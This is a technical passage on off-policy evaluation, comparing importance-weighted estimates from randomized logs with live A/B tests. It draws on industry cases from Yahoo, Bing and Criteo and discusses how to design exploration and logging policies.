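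Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, put numbers on the difference. Let N be the number of records, K the number of policies to evaluate, and p the smallest probability that the logging policy gives to any action. With outcomes between 0 and 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all K policies from one log have a margin of error of

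√( C / (pN) × log(K / δ) ),

where C is a small constant. If the operator instead divides the same N records among K separate live tests, the margin could be as large as

C × √( K / N × log(K / δ) ).

In the first formula, K appears only inside the logarithm. At δ = 0.05, evaluating a thousand policies takes about 3.3 times as much data as evaluating one, and a billion policies take about eight times as much. In the second formula, K also appears outside the logarithm, so a thousand policies take about 3,300 times as much data as one. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which testing a billion policies takes only as much data as 21 A/B tests.

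The drawback of the log is that its estimates become less precise as p gets smaller. In the help service p is 0.05, so the first formula has a factor of 1 / 0.05 = 20 where the second has K. Leaving the constants aside, the randomized log gives tighter estimates than live tests only when there are more than about 20 policies to compare. With two or three candidates, all ready to run, live tests give tighter estimates of each one's value. Comparing many policies also creates another problem, since the policy with the highest estimate out of thousands may just have been lucky. Kuzborskij and colleagues therefore rank candidates by a lower confidence bound on their value, and show that choosing by the raw estimates can give very poor results.

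Evaluating two policies from one shared log can identify the better one more reliably than an A/B test. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) reports an experiment with 10,000 simulated trials in which one policy was truly better than the other. When the two policies were fairly similar, comparing their average outcomes in an A/B test picked the wrong one 27.49% of the time. Inverse propensity weighting, using only records from the worse policy, picked the wrong one 9.05% of the time. However, the A/B test measured the better policy's own value more precisely.

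The explanation lies in the variance of a difference:

Var(estimate 1 − estimate 2) = Var(estimate 1) + Var(estimate 2) − 2 × Cov(estimate 1, estimate 2).

An A/B test uses separate customers for each policy, so the covariance between the two policies' estimates is zero. If one group happens to contain easier customers, its policy looks better than it is. When both estimates come from the same log, an unusual number of easy customers raises both, and most of the error cancels in the difference between them.

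Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2025), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, consider the extreme case of two identical policies. An ordinary A/B test would still show a random difference between them, but weighting gives a difference of exactly zero because every weight is 1. They use weighting to improve the analysis of A/B tests whose policies have known probabilities. When the policies have nothing in common, their method reduces to the usual comparison of averages. A related method by Konishi and colleagues needed only half as much A/B data for the same rate of wrong choices. Recorded probabilities are therefore useful even to an operator who plans to run a live test.

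Sakhi and colleagues nevertheless state that off-policy estimates can't generally replace A/B tests. A live test doesn't need propensities or shared actions, so it can compare the current router with a completely new assistant, or with a system whose probabilities nobody can calculate. It also catches logging mistakes, such as the faulty load balancer. Karampatziakis and colleagues recommend A/B testing a new policy even after a good offline result, for this kind of reason.

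A live test can also measure effects that build up over time. In the help service's log, a customer with a hard request usually gets B and occasionally A. The log can show whether A resolves that request, but not whether customers who get A every time for a year become frustrated and stop writing in. Bottou and colleagues state explicitly that their estimates for advertising assume users and advertisers don't react to the new system.

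Such reactions can be large. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects evidence from industry, including a multi-year experiment in which the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements. The effects after one year could be more than double those after two months. In a YouTube experiment that ran for over four months, the benefit of more varied recommendations kept growing. A two-month A/B test would also have understated Pandora's effect, so A/B tests have this advantage only if they run long enough and keep each user in the same group.

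Even then, one group can affect the other. In ride-sharing, for example, sending a driver to one passenger can leave another waiting. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) points out that traditional A/B testing usually relies on the assumption that there are no such carryover effects.

### When decisions come in sequence

Now suppose that a customer sends several hard messages in one conversation, and the service picks A or B separately for each. The probability of a sequence of choices is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the weights multiply too. A logged conversation matches a target that uses A five times in a row with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, and any match would have a weight of 20⁵ = 3.2 million. A log of a million five-message conversations has about a 73% chance of containing no match. An A/B test of the same size that gave 5% of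 customers assistant A throughout would have about 50,000 matches.

The effective sample size is much larger when the target policy is closer to the logging policy. Suppose the target uses A for 10% of hard messages instead of 5%. A million conversations of ten messages each then have an effective sample size of about 600,000. This falls to about 77,000 at 50 messages each and about 5,900 at 100. The decline is still exponential in the length of the conversation, but slower. Researchers call this decline the *curse of horizon*, where the horizon is the number of steps.

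A partial remedy is to weight each outcome only by the decisions that came before it. If the customer rates every reply, the rating of the second reply doesn't depend on who writes the fifth, so its weight needs only two factors instead of five. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that this doesn't always reduce the variance, and worked out conditions under which it does.

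A more powerful remedy relies on different paths leading to the same situation. Suppose many conversations reach the point where the customer has proved their identity and is waiting for a refund. If nothing earlier affects what happens next, an evaluator can combine the part before this point in one conversation with the part after it in another. The weight then depends on how often each policy reaches that situation rather than on the whole path that led to it.

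Yin and colleagues review methods of this kind, called *marginalized importance sampling*. The squared error of ordinary weighting can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, and so can that of the doubly robust estimator. With the best marginalized methods, the squared error scales as H²/n, where n is the number of logged sequences. These methods require a manageable number of distinct situations. The logging policy must reach all of them and sometimes take each action the target policy would take there. Most importantly, the recorded situation must contain everything relevant about the past.

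That last condition often fails. The customer's patience affects how the conversation ends, but the log doesn't record it. An evaluator could define the situation as the entire conversation so far, but few conversations are identical, so the weights would grow exponentially again.

### Logging policies that depend on history

Researchers have therefore looked for conditions under which evaluation needs only a manageable number of records even though part of the state is hidden. The standard model of sequential decisions with a hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, studied three conditions: every action has at least some minimum probability, the logged histories cover all the hidden states, and later events carry enough information to infer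 the current hidden state. They proved that under these conditions, an evaluator who fits a model of the whole environment needs a number of records that grows only polynomially with the horizon, if the logging policy ignores history or a single observation is enough to infer the hidden state. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the problem is intractable when the logging policy depends on history and the evaluator needs several later steps to infer the state.

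*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, September 2026) proved this under one definition of "enough information". In the proof, a traveler moves through two corridors that look identical. At each step the traveler can continue in the same corridor, pass a gate into the upper one, or pass a gate into the lower one. At the end the traveler receives a reward with probability 1/4 in one corridor and 3/4 in the other. The target policy always continues. The evaluator knows everything except which corridor the first "continue" leads to, so the target policy's value is either 1/4 or 3/4.

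The logging policy picks its first action uniformly at random. After that, it continues with probability 2/3 until it first uses a gate, and from then on it repeats the last gate it used with probability 2/3. In both cases, the other two actions have probability 1/6 each. So every action always has a probability of at least 1/6, and the traveler is often in each corridor. Because the policy tends to repeat its last gate, its later actions are also informative about the current corridor. All three conditions therefore hold, with constants that don't get worse as the journey gets longer.

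But once the traveler has passed a gate, the last gate determines the corridor, and the evaluator can't tell from the record where the first step led. Only journeys without any gate help the evaluator. Their share is (1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2) for journeys of H steps, which is about 15% for four steps and 1 in 22,000 for 24 steps. To estimate the target's value to within 1/8 with 90% reliability, the evaluator needs 43 logged journeys of four steps or 143,982 of 24 steps. The number needed grows in proportion to (3/2)^H.

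This limit applies to every possible estimator, even one with unlimited computing power and complete descriptions of both candidate worlds. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main proofs. Better data removes the difficulty. Seven journeys of any length are enough if the evaluator runs the target policy itself, and four are enough if the log shows the corridor after the first step.

The theorem doesn't rule out useful logs from history-dependent policies. Jajoo built the example to be as hard as possible, and the theorem's definition of "enough information" averages over all the histories that lead to a state. The theorem doesn't cover the stricter assumption that later events are informative after each particular history. Evaluation can also remain practical if the distant past soon stops mattering, or if the log covers every combination of the hidden state and the logging policy's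 memory. In the corridors, the combination that matters is "has never used a gate", which becomes rarer with every step.

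## Tests against live results in news, search and advertising

Weighting is guaranteed to give the right average only if the recorded probabilities are the true ones and people respond to each choice as they would if the new policy were running. These conditions can easily fail on a working website. Researchers can check how much this matters by estimating a policy's results from a randomized log, running the same policy on live users, and comparing the two figures.

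### Yahoo's front page

The founding test of this kind, described by Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one news article with a large picture. Software normally chose the article from a pool of about 20 maintained by editors. From November 1 to 10, 2009, one group of visitors, the "random bucket", instead saw an article picked at random from the pool. This produced about 40 million records, each showing whether the visitor clicked on the article.

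The researchers used this log to evaluate other policies by a method called *replay*. A program goes through the records in order and keeps only those in which the visitor saw the article the new policy would have shown. The estimate is the click rate among the kept records. Each of the 20 articles had the same chance of appearing, so the program keeps about 2 million of the 40 million records, and whether it keeps a record doesn't depend on how likely that visitor was to click. For a fixed policy, replay gives the same answer as the self-normalized estimator, because every match has a weight of 20 and every mismatch a weight of 0.

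Replay also works for a policy that learns from experience. The program gives the policy only the surviving records to learn from, as if no other visitors had come. Li and colleagues prove that any history is exactly as likely under replay as it would be live. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but it isn't always accurate. In their counterexample, a policy looks at a random feature of the first visitor and then commits either to an action that always succeeds or to one that always fails. Its average success rate is 0.5, but a single run gives an estimate of 0 or 1, however long the log is.

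For the live comparison, another group of visitors saw the article with the highest estimated click rate, and the software updated these estimates every five minutes. The researchers replayed that sequence of choices on the random bucket from the same ten days. The replayed click rates were very close to the live ones, for individual articles with more than 20,000 live views and for the policy overall on each day. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of surviving records, so four times as much data about halved it.

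The researchers got this agreement only after counting consecutive views of the same article by the same person as one view. Live visitors who came back to the page often saw the same article again and were probably less likely to click on it with each view, whereas visitors in the random bucket usually saw something new.

Business rules caused a bigger problem in their tests of learning policies. Yahoo sometimes forced an article onto the page for a set period, and the logs didn't record when, so live click rates differed from the replayed ones by a factor that changed from day to day. The researchers divided each policy's replayed click rate by its live one and checked whether this ratio was the same for different policies on the same day. They first compared a policy that showed everyone the most popular article with one that picked the most popular article for each of 18 age and gender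 groups. Over 16 days, the line relating the two ratios had a slope of 1.019, where 1 would mean the rules affected both policies equally. For a more personalized policy, tested over 18 days in 2010, the slope was 1.113.

Li and colleagues conclude that replay can reliably compare policies even when it can't predict their exact click rates. The first slope supports this well, but the second supports it less. If the line passes close to zero, replay inflated one policy's click rate by about 11% relative to the other's. Yahoo was looking for gains of about this size. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, had estimated from recorded random traffic that a personalized algorithm would get 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that ignored context. Chance error was smaller. When the researchers replayed three learning algorithms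 100 times on random halves of about 4 million visits, the estimates typically varied by only 1% to 2.5%.

### Bing's advertising thresholds

Yahoo could show random articles at little risk because its editors had already selected every article in the pool. Showing random advertisements on a search page would be much more costly, so Bottou and colleagues randomized a setting of Bing's advertising system instead.

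Bing placed some ads in the main column of the results page and others in a sidebar. To appear in the main column, an ad needed a minimum score, called the *reserve*. An ad's score was roughly the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. In the experiment, the system multiplied the usual reserves on each page by a random number. These numbers averaged 1, and 95% of them fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The team collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks.

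Bottou and colleagues used this log to estimate what would have happened with higher or lower reserves. For reserves 18% lower, for example, they imagined drawing the random multipliers from a distribution averaging 0.82 instead of 1. They weighted each page by the probability density of its multiplier under the imagined distribution divided by its density under the real one. A page that drew 0.6 therefore counts as about 2.2 pages, and one that drew 1.2 counts as about half a page.

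Researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals for the number of ads in the main column, the number of clicks and the revenue per page. The revenue estimates were the noisiest, because ad prices are high for a few very competitive searches. During the same five weeks, a second, equally large group of pages ran with reserves about 18% lower, and its results closely matched the estimates.

The estimates became much less certain for settings outside the range that the experiment had explored. By the effective sample size formula, the 22 million pages are equivalent to about 14 million for an 18% cut but only about 106,000 for a 50% cut. Compared with a third group of pages that used the normal fixed reserves, the randomness slightly increased the number of ads in the main column, but clicks and revenue didn't change significantly.

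The team could also use the same log to answer questions that nobody had planned for, such as the effect of setting different reserves for the searches "car insurance" and "common cause principle". They made the estimates more precise by using the fact that people respond to the ads they see, not to the reserve. Many multipliers produce the same page. If the current settings would produce a page 22% of the time and the proposed settings 34% of the time, the page's weight is 34/22, or about 1.5, whichever multiplier the system drew. This made the click estimates accurate over a wider range of reserves. Estimating revenue required a more complicated version of the method, because the price of a click also depends on the scores.

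However, the live check could not test the assumption that users and advertisers don't react to the change. The experiment assigned page views rather than people to the groups, so nobody consistently saw pages with lower reserves. The close match therefore confirms only the immediate effect.

### Criteo's banners

The advertising company Criteo fills banners with products that a user might want to buy. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, released a log of 103 million of these banners, each with one to six products. Criteo's system drew the products one at a time, favoring those with higher scores, and recorded the probability of the complete banner.

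The researchers tested this log by checking the average weight, which should be 1 because the log had full support. The table gives their results for a target that picks products uniformly at random. The last three columns show clicks per 10,000 banners.

| Products in banner | Average weight | Random policy, plain weighting | Random policy, self-normalized | Criteo's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
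| 1 | 0.982 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 0.860 | 62.4 | 72.6 | 64.3 |
| 5 | 0.373 | 58.6 | 157.3 | 126.0 |
| 6 | 0.506 | 48.2 | 95.2 | 90.6 |

With one product, the two estimates nearly agree. With five, they differ by a factor of 2.7, and the self-normalized estimate implies that random products would get 25% more clicks than Criteo's own choices, which is hard to believe. The confidence intervals were too narrow to show how large the error was. With five products, the 99% interval for the average weight was about 0.26 to 0.49, which excludes the true value of 1.

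The cause is the number of possible banners. A six-product banner could draw on up to 60 candidates, which allows about 36 billion ordered selections, far more than the log contained. In theory every banner had some chance of being logged, but most of those that a random policy would show never appeared, and a few of those that did had enormous weights. Lefortier and colleagues therefore limited their main comparison to banners with one product. In that comparison, the best policy they trained from the log had an estimated 58.0 clicks per 10,000, compared with 53.5 for Criteo's own policy, but they did not run it on live users.

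Later work at Criteo did compare offline estimates with live results. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) used 39 A/B tests covering a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, they estimated how much better or worse the new policy would do using only data from the existing one, then compared the estimate with the difference the test had measured.

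Plain weighting was too noisy to support any decision, so they had to clip the weights, but no limit worked well. To detect a 1% improvement in one typical test, they needed a limit below about 100 to control the noise, but above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias. They chose 100, which controlled the noise but left no guarantee that the bias was small enough.

Clipping at that level is a particular problem for recommendations. The largest weights belong to products that the new policy shows much more often than the old one, and if the new policy is an improvement, these are probably the products that make it better. Clipping removes much of the credit for them. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights helps, but it can still give the wrong answer when clipping affects some customers more than others. In an example from Gilotte and colleagues, 10% of customers are registered and produce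 an average outcome of 10 under the old policy and 12 under the new one. The other 90% produce 1 under both. The old policy's value is 1.9 and the new one's is 2.1. If clipping removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the estimate for the new policy is

(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 1.8,

so the better policy looks worse. Correcting for the lost weight separately within each group gives the right answer of 2.1. Criteo's two new estimators do this for groups of similar contexts or for each context individually.

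| Estimator, with weights clipped at 100 | Correlation with live differences | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| One correction for all customers | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Correction by group | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Correction for each context | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

These results are much weaker than Yahoo's or Bing's, and the margins of error are wide (plus or minus 0.13 for the correlation of 0.49). Part of the gap is due to noise in the A/B tests, which would keep even a perfect estimator's correlation below 1. But almost half of the improvements the best estimator predicted were not real. It is still useful for deciding what to test because, as Gilotte and colleagues point out, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary A/B test, while a missed improvement may never be reconsidered. The log and the live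 result came from the same weeks, which made the task easier in one respect than real forecasting.

### New items and small differences

Weighting has had similar problems in more recent work. In the comparison at Meta by Malmir and colleagues, for example, it often failed to pick the best of several nearly tied policies. Such near ties are common because most changes to a mature system are small.

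Weighting can still make the live test more precise, as in the method of Sakhi and colleagues. In *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, Jeunen (2026) gives zero weight to requests on which both policies would certainly choose the same item. Suppose two versions of a recommender agree on 90% of requests, and each handles half of the traffic. If outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, the variance falls to about a tenth, as it would with ten times the traffic. Konishi and colleagues get a similar benefit by comparing both policies with an imaginary one between them. The evidence for these two methods comes from simulated tests, though Konishi and colleagues built theirs from real video recommendation logs.

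New items are harder to evaluate. In large recommenders, a *candidate generator* usually narrows a huge catalog to a short list, and a second policy chooses from that list. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, considers what happens when a company replaces the candidate generator. The new one may list items that the old one never did. Those items lack support in the logged data even if the second policy chose at random, so plain weighting tends to undervalue the new generator.

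Their remedy groups each new item with similar old ones, uses the old items' outcomes as a substitute, and predicts the remaining difference with a model. They tested it on a public log from a fashion retailer that had shown 80 items at random. They deleted all records of 40 items and then estimated the value of a policy that could choose from all 80. The ordinary doubly robust estimator had a mean squared error 3.5 times that of the new method. When each old item formed its own group, a simpler version without the model had a bias about 60 times as large for the missing items as for the others. The tests used public and simulated data rather than Amazon's live traffic. To get real evidence about new items, an operator has to put some randomness into the first stage or run a live test.

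*External Evaluation of Ranking Models under Extreme Position Bias* (Fairstein) reports that a model accurately predicted the purchase rates of several rankers for part of Amazon's voice-shopping traffic. The evidence for this accuracy came from showing each ranker's results to real users.

### Feedback loops

Many companies test a new recommender without using recorded probabilities. They hide some recorded clicks and measure how often the recommender ranks the clicked items near the top. This favors whatever the old system showed, because nobody can click on an item that never appeared.

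Suppose a news site shows a football story to 9,000 randomly chosen visitors and an election story to another 1,000. The football story gets 450 clicks (5%), and the election story gets 100 (10%). A recommender that always picks football matches 450 of the 550 recorded clicks, or 82%. One that always picks the election story matches only 18%, although it would get twice as many clicks. Weighting corrects this by dividing each story's clicks by the recorded probability of showing it. For 10,000 visitors, the estimates are 450 / 0.9 = 500 clicks for football and 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 for the election.

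If the site trains its next recommender on the raw clicks, the new system will probably show football even more often, and the next log will contain even less about the election. Wang and colleagues warn that testing new models on data from earlier ones creates *feedback loops* like this one and leaves "blind spots".

Ordinary offline metrics sometimes predict live results. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a large live experiment at the German online retailer OTTO. They gave different groups of customers versions of one model that did well on different offline metrics, and found significant links between the offline metrics and clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold. But OTTO needed a live experiment to find these links, and they may not hold for a different kind of recommender.

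Feedback loops can also affect live tests. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes this problem at the gaming company Roblox. A new model in an A/B test typically serves few users and learns from data that the existing model's choices have shaped. The test therefore often underestimates how well the new model would do if it served everyone. An offline estimate that matches such a test may have the same error. Yahoo's comparison of learning policies largely avoided this problem because all three policies learned from the same random bucket.

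### Clicks as a test case

These companies tested off-policy evaluation under unusually favorable conditions. Clicks come soon after the choice, if at all, and a dull article or irrelevant ad does little harm. The companies could therefore collect tens of millions of randomized records in a few weeks. An organization that makes 2,000 decisions a year, each among 20 options, would get only about 100 usable records from replay.

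Clicks are also an imperfect measure of what a company or its users want. Bottou and colleagues note that deceptive ads can attract many clicks and send people to spam sites, and that users who see too many irrelevant ads can learn to ignore all ads. Even a perfect estimate of the click rate could therefore lead a company to choose the worse policy. The live comparisons don't establish how well the method works when the outcome takes years to appear, or when a bad random choice does permanent harm.

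## How much to randomise, and where

Yahoo lost little by randomising, but other operators have to weigh what they lose against the precision they gain. Suppose B resolves 80% of hard requests in the help service and A resolves 60%. Each hard request sent to A instead of B then means 0.2 fewer resolved requests on average. The table shows the results for 10,000 hard requests, using the self-normalized estimator for A's success rate.

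| Exploration rate (ε) | Hard requests sent to A | Successes lost | Standard error of A's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 20 | 0.049 |
| 0.10 | 500 | 100 | 0.022 |
| 0.40 | 2,000 | 400 | 0.011 |
| 1.00 (an even split) | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.007 |

An even split costs ten times as much as ε = 0.10 but makes the error only about three times smaller. Let Δ be the gap between the two success rates, σ² the variance of a single outcome under A, and s the standard error the managers want. Then

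successes lost = Δ × σ² / s².

Here Δ × σ² = 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048, so getting a standard error of 0.022 means losing about 100 successes, and halving that error means losing about 400. The loss doesn't depend on the total number of requests. A service with a million hard requests would still need to send only 500 of them to A, so it could set ε at 0.001. Large systems can therefore use small exploration rates, while a small service must either explore more or wait longer. The loss also grows in proportion to the number of questions. If managers want an equally precise answer for each of ten kinds of hard request, they need 500 random requests of each kind.

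Δ is unknown in advance. If A had turned out to be as good as B, the experiment would have lost no successes and saved some of B's fees.

The operator can also choose where to explore. An exploration rate of 0.10 on all traffic sends 500 of 10,000 simple requests to B, which adds to the bill and doesn't help answer management's question about A. Exploring only on hard requests avoids this expense, but the operator then can't tell from the log whether B would do better on simple ones.

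### Three ways to randomize

The help service uses the simplest scheme, called *ε-greedy*. With K possible actions, the preferred action has probability 1 − ε + ε/K and every other action has probability ε/K. The service therefore tries a terrible action as often as one almost as good as the preferred action.

*Softmax* randomisation instead uses a model's predictions. If μ̂(a, x) is the predicted success rate of action a in context x, the probability of choosing a is proportional to exp(α × μ̂(a, x)). Setting α to 0 gives every action the same chance, and a very large α almost always picks the action with the highest prediction. With α = 15 and predictions of 80% for B and 60% for A, about 4.7% of requests go to A. A's share rises to about 43% if the predictions are 70% for B and 68% for A, and falls to 0.25% if they are 80% and 40%. Softmax thus explores most where the model predicts that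 exploring will lose little. But it collects little data on actions the model rates far below the best, so if the model underrates one of them, the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

*Top-k* randomisation picks one of the k actions with the highest predictions, each with equal probability, and never picks the rest. This avoids the worst choices, but the logged data then lack support for any target policy that uses an excluded action.

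Douglas and colleagues compared such schemes in a simulation with a large catalog, where the target policy chose among 200 top items with equal probability. With the best setting for each scheme, softmax had a mean squared error almost 50 times that of top-k. The best k was 181 for a log of 1,000 records and 249 for one of 100,000. The best k was higher for the larger log because more data reduces noise but not the bias from excluded items. They therefore suggest starting with k near the number of actions the target policy is likely to use.

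### The best log for a known question

The same paper works out which logging probabilities give the most precise estimate. For outcomes of 0 or 1 and a single context, the variance contributed by each observation under inverse propensity weighting is

Σ π(a)² × μ(a) / π₀(a) − V²,

where π is the target policy, π₀ the logging policy, μ(a) the success rate of action a, and V the target policy's value. The designer can change only π₀. Two considerations compete, which the researchers call the *reward–coverage trade-off*. Coverage means giving more probability to actions that the target policy often takes. Reward means giving more probability to actions that often succeed, because a failure adds 0 to the estimate whatever its weight, while a success adds its full weight. A frequently successful action with a small logging probability therefore makes the estimate jump around.

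If the designer knows both the target policy and the success rates, the variance is lowest when π₀(a) is proportional to π(a) × √μ(a). Suppose the target policy picks each of two actions half the time, and their success rates are 0.64 and 0.04. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.2, so the best logging policy takes the first action 80% of the time. This gives a variance of 0.5² − 0.34² = 0.134 per observation, compared with 0.34 − 0.34² = 0.224 from running the target policy, so the same precision takes 60% as many observations. The success rate during data collection is also higher, at 52% compared with 34% for the target policy.

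When the target policy favors weak actions, the two considerations conflict. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, two actions have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The best logging policy takes the better action about 96% of the time if the target policy takes it 90% of the time, but only 25% of the time if the target policy takes it 10% of the time.

The best policy changes when the designer knows less. In the next table, "best" means having the smallest worst-case squared error among policies that ensure support. The worst case is taken over the possibilities that the designer's knowledge doesn't rule out. The last column continues the example with success rates of 0.64 and 0.04.

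| What the designer knows | Best logging policy | Probabilities in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the target policy nor the success rates | Uniform | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Only the success rates | μ(a) / (c + μ(a)²), with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1 | 0.88 / 0.12 |
| Only the target policy | The target policy itself | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Both | Proportional to π(a) × √μ(a) | 0.80 / 0.20 |

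Uniform randomization is best in the first row because the worst target policy for any log always takes the action with the least data, and equal probabilities make that action as common as possible. But few operators need protection against every possible target policy. In the simulation described earlier, 1,000 well-chosen records matched 100,000 uniform ones. An estimate from only 1,000 uniform records would be exactly 0 about nine times in ten and usually 1 otherwise, while the true value was a little under 0.1.

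Designers who expect to evaluate one of several policies can replace π(a) in the formula with the square root of the average of π(a)² over the candidates. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that managers will ask about sending everything to A, and otherwise they will ask about sending everything to B. The square roots are 0.50 for A and 0.87 for B, so A would get 37% of the log instead of 25%, before any adjustment for success rates.

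The formula for the case where both are known requires every success rate, and an operator who knew those wouldn't need the experiment. A model's predictions can stand in for the true rates, but bad predictions can increase the variance. If the model had the two success rates the wrong way round, the system would take the better action only 20% of the time during logging, and the variance would be 0.697, about three times that of running the target policy. Douglas and colleagues therefore recommend moving each prediction toward the average prediction for that context, by a fraction equal to the share of the predictions' variance that is noise. The operator can estimate this share by comparing predictions with outcomes in older records that the model did not train on. If half of the variance is noise, predictions of 0.64 and 0.04 become 0.49 and 0.19, and the logging probabilities move closer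 to even, at 0.62 and 0.38.

The formula also depends on the estimator. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Tucker and Joachims, 2022) gives a more general version that uses the average squared outcome instead of the success rate. If the operator records successes as 0 and failures as −1, the best log in the example changes from 0.80 / 0.20 to 0.38 / 0.62, even though the customers are the same. With a doubly robust estimator and accurate predictions, only the unpredictable part of each outcome matters, and the best log is about 0.71 / 0.29. The advantage of logging successful actions therefore comes partly from using plain weighting.

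If a target policy always makes the same choice in a given context, running that policy produces the log that evaluates it most precisely. To evaluate "send everything to A" this way, the help service would have to send every hard request to A and lose 2,000 successes in 10,000. Few managers would agree to that, so a practical design also has to limit the loss.

At the other extreme, even a tiny probability is usually better than none. Douglas and colleagues give a condition under which including an action always reduces the mean squared error of plain weighting. With 10,000 hard requests, choosing A with a probability above about 1 in 6,000 meets that condition. At that probability, A would handle only one or two of the requests, so the estimate would be extremely noisy. Including A still reduces the error, but only because plain weighting would count every reply from A as a failure if A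 were left out.

### Putting a ceiling on the loss

Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, require the logging policy to earn at least a fixed share of what the existing *production policy* would earn. If nothing is known about the success rates, guaranteeing a share of 80% means that each action must keep at least 80% of its usual probability. If one action fell below that level, the guarantee would fail in the case where only that action ever succeeds. For the same reason, the rule must hold separately for every kind of request.

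Suppose the production policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The usual approach mixes in uniform choices as far as the guarantee allows, which gives 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48. Zhu and Kveton's method, *water-filling*, keeps 80% of each probability (0.08, 0.24 and 0.48) and uses the remaining 0.20 to raise the lowest probabilities to the same level, which gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. Because the lowest probability is now 0.26 instead of 0.205, the operator needs only about 62% as many records for the same worst-case guarantee on the margin of error.

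For the help service, with a fixed rule and two assistants, water-filling gives the same answer as ε-greedy. If the service must keep 95% of B's success rate on hard requests, it can send 5% of them to A. If earlier tests show that A resolves at least 40% of hard requests and B resolves at most 85%, the service can raise that share to about 9.4% under the same guarantee.

A design can be more efficient still if its only purpose is to compare two policies. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) gives an example in which a baseline policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and a target policy takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both take the third action equally often, so its success rate doesn't affect the difference between them, and data about it is wasted. Without a limit on losses, the best logging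 policy takes each action in proportion to the size of the difference between its two probabilities.

The table compares four designs. The third column shows the part of a variance bound that depends on the log, and the last column shows the share of the baseline's successes that the design is certain to keep.

| Design | Probabilities | Variance term | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most precise, with no limit | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.36 | 0% |
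| A/B test, half to each policy | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.72 | 62.5% |
| 90% baseline, 10% target | 0.37, 0.13, 0.50 | 0.94 | 92.5% |
| Most precise that keeps 90% | 0.36, 0.19, 0.45 | 0.72 | 90% |

The last design is as precise as the A/B test by this measure and has a much stronger guarantee. In simulations by Wan and colleagues, their method gave smaller errors than either the usual mixture or Zhu and Kveton's design, and almost never exceeded the permitted loss. A/B tests and uniform exploration were slightly more precise when the permitted loss was very small, but they often exceeded it. However, an efficient design produces a specialized log, so a designer who gives the third action little data can't later answer a new question about it.

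Many operators already have a log and want to know what to add. Tucker and Joachims choose the extra records so that the combined log is as informative as possible, and weight each outcome using the average probability of its action across both periods. Suppose the help service has logged 10,000 hard requests, all sent to B, and wants to evaluate a policy that would send half of such requests to A. The log already has plenty of data on B, so if the service can run 1,000 more requests, the method sends all of them to A, rather than the 500 that the target policy would send.

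Tucker and Joachims tested their method on Yahoo's records of randomly chosen news articles, adding 100 records to 900 existing ones. In most settings, their way of choosing the extra records gave a much lower variance than picking articles uniformly or with the target policy. But the method sets no explicit limit on losses, and combining the old and new records assumes that users behaved the same way in both periods.

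### Exploring to learn

Many deployed systems already explore, using *bandit algorithms* that learn which action is best while they run. These are usually designed to keep *regret* low, meaning the number of successes lost compared with always taking the best action. Keeping regret low requires learning only whether A is worse than B. Managers at the help service also need to know how much worse, since a cheap assistant might be worth using if it is 5 points worse but not if it is 30 points worse.

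A good bandit algorithm therefore tries A less often just when the managers would want more data. For success rates of 60% and 80%, a classic lower bound implies that an efficient algorithm will try A roughly 90 times in 10,000 requests and 130 times in a million. After a million requests, the standard error of A's estimated success rate would still be about 4.3 percentage points.

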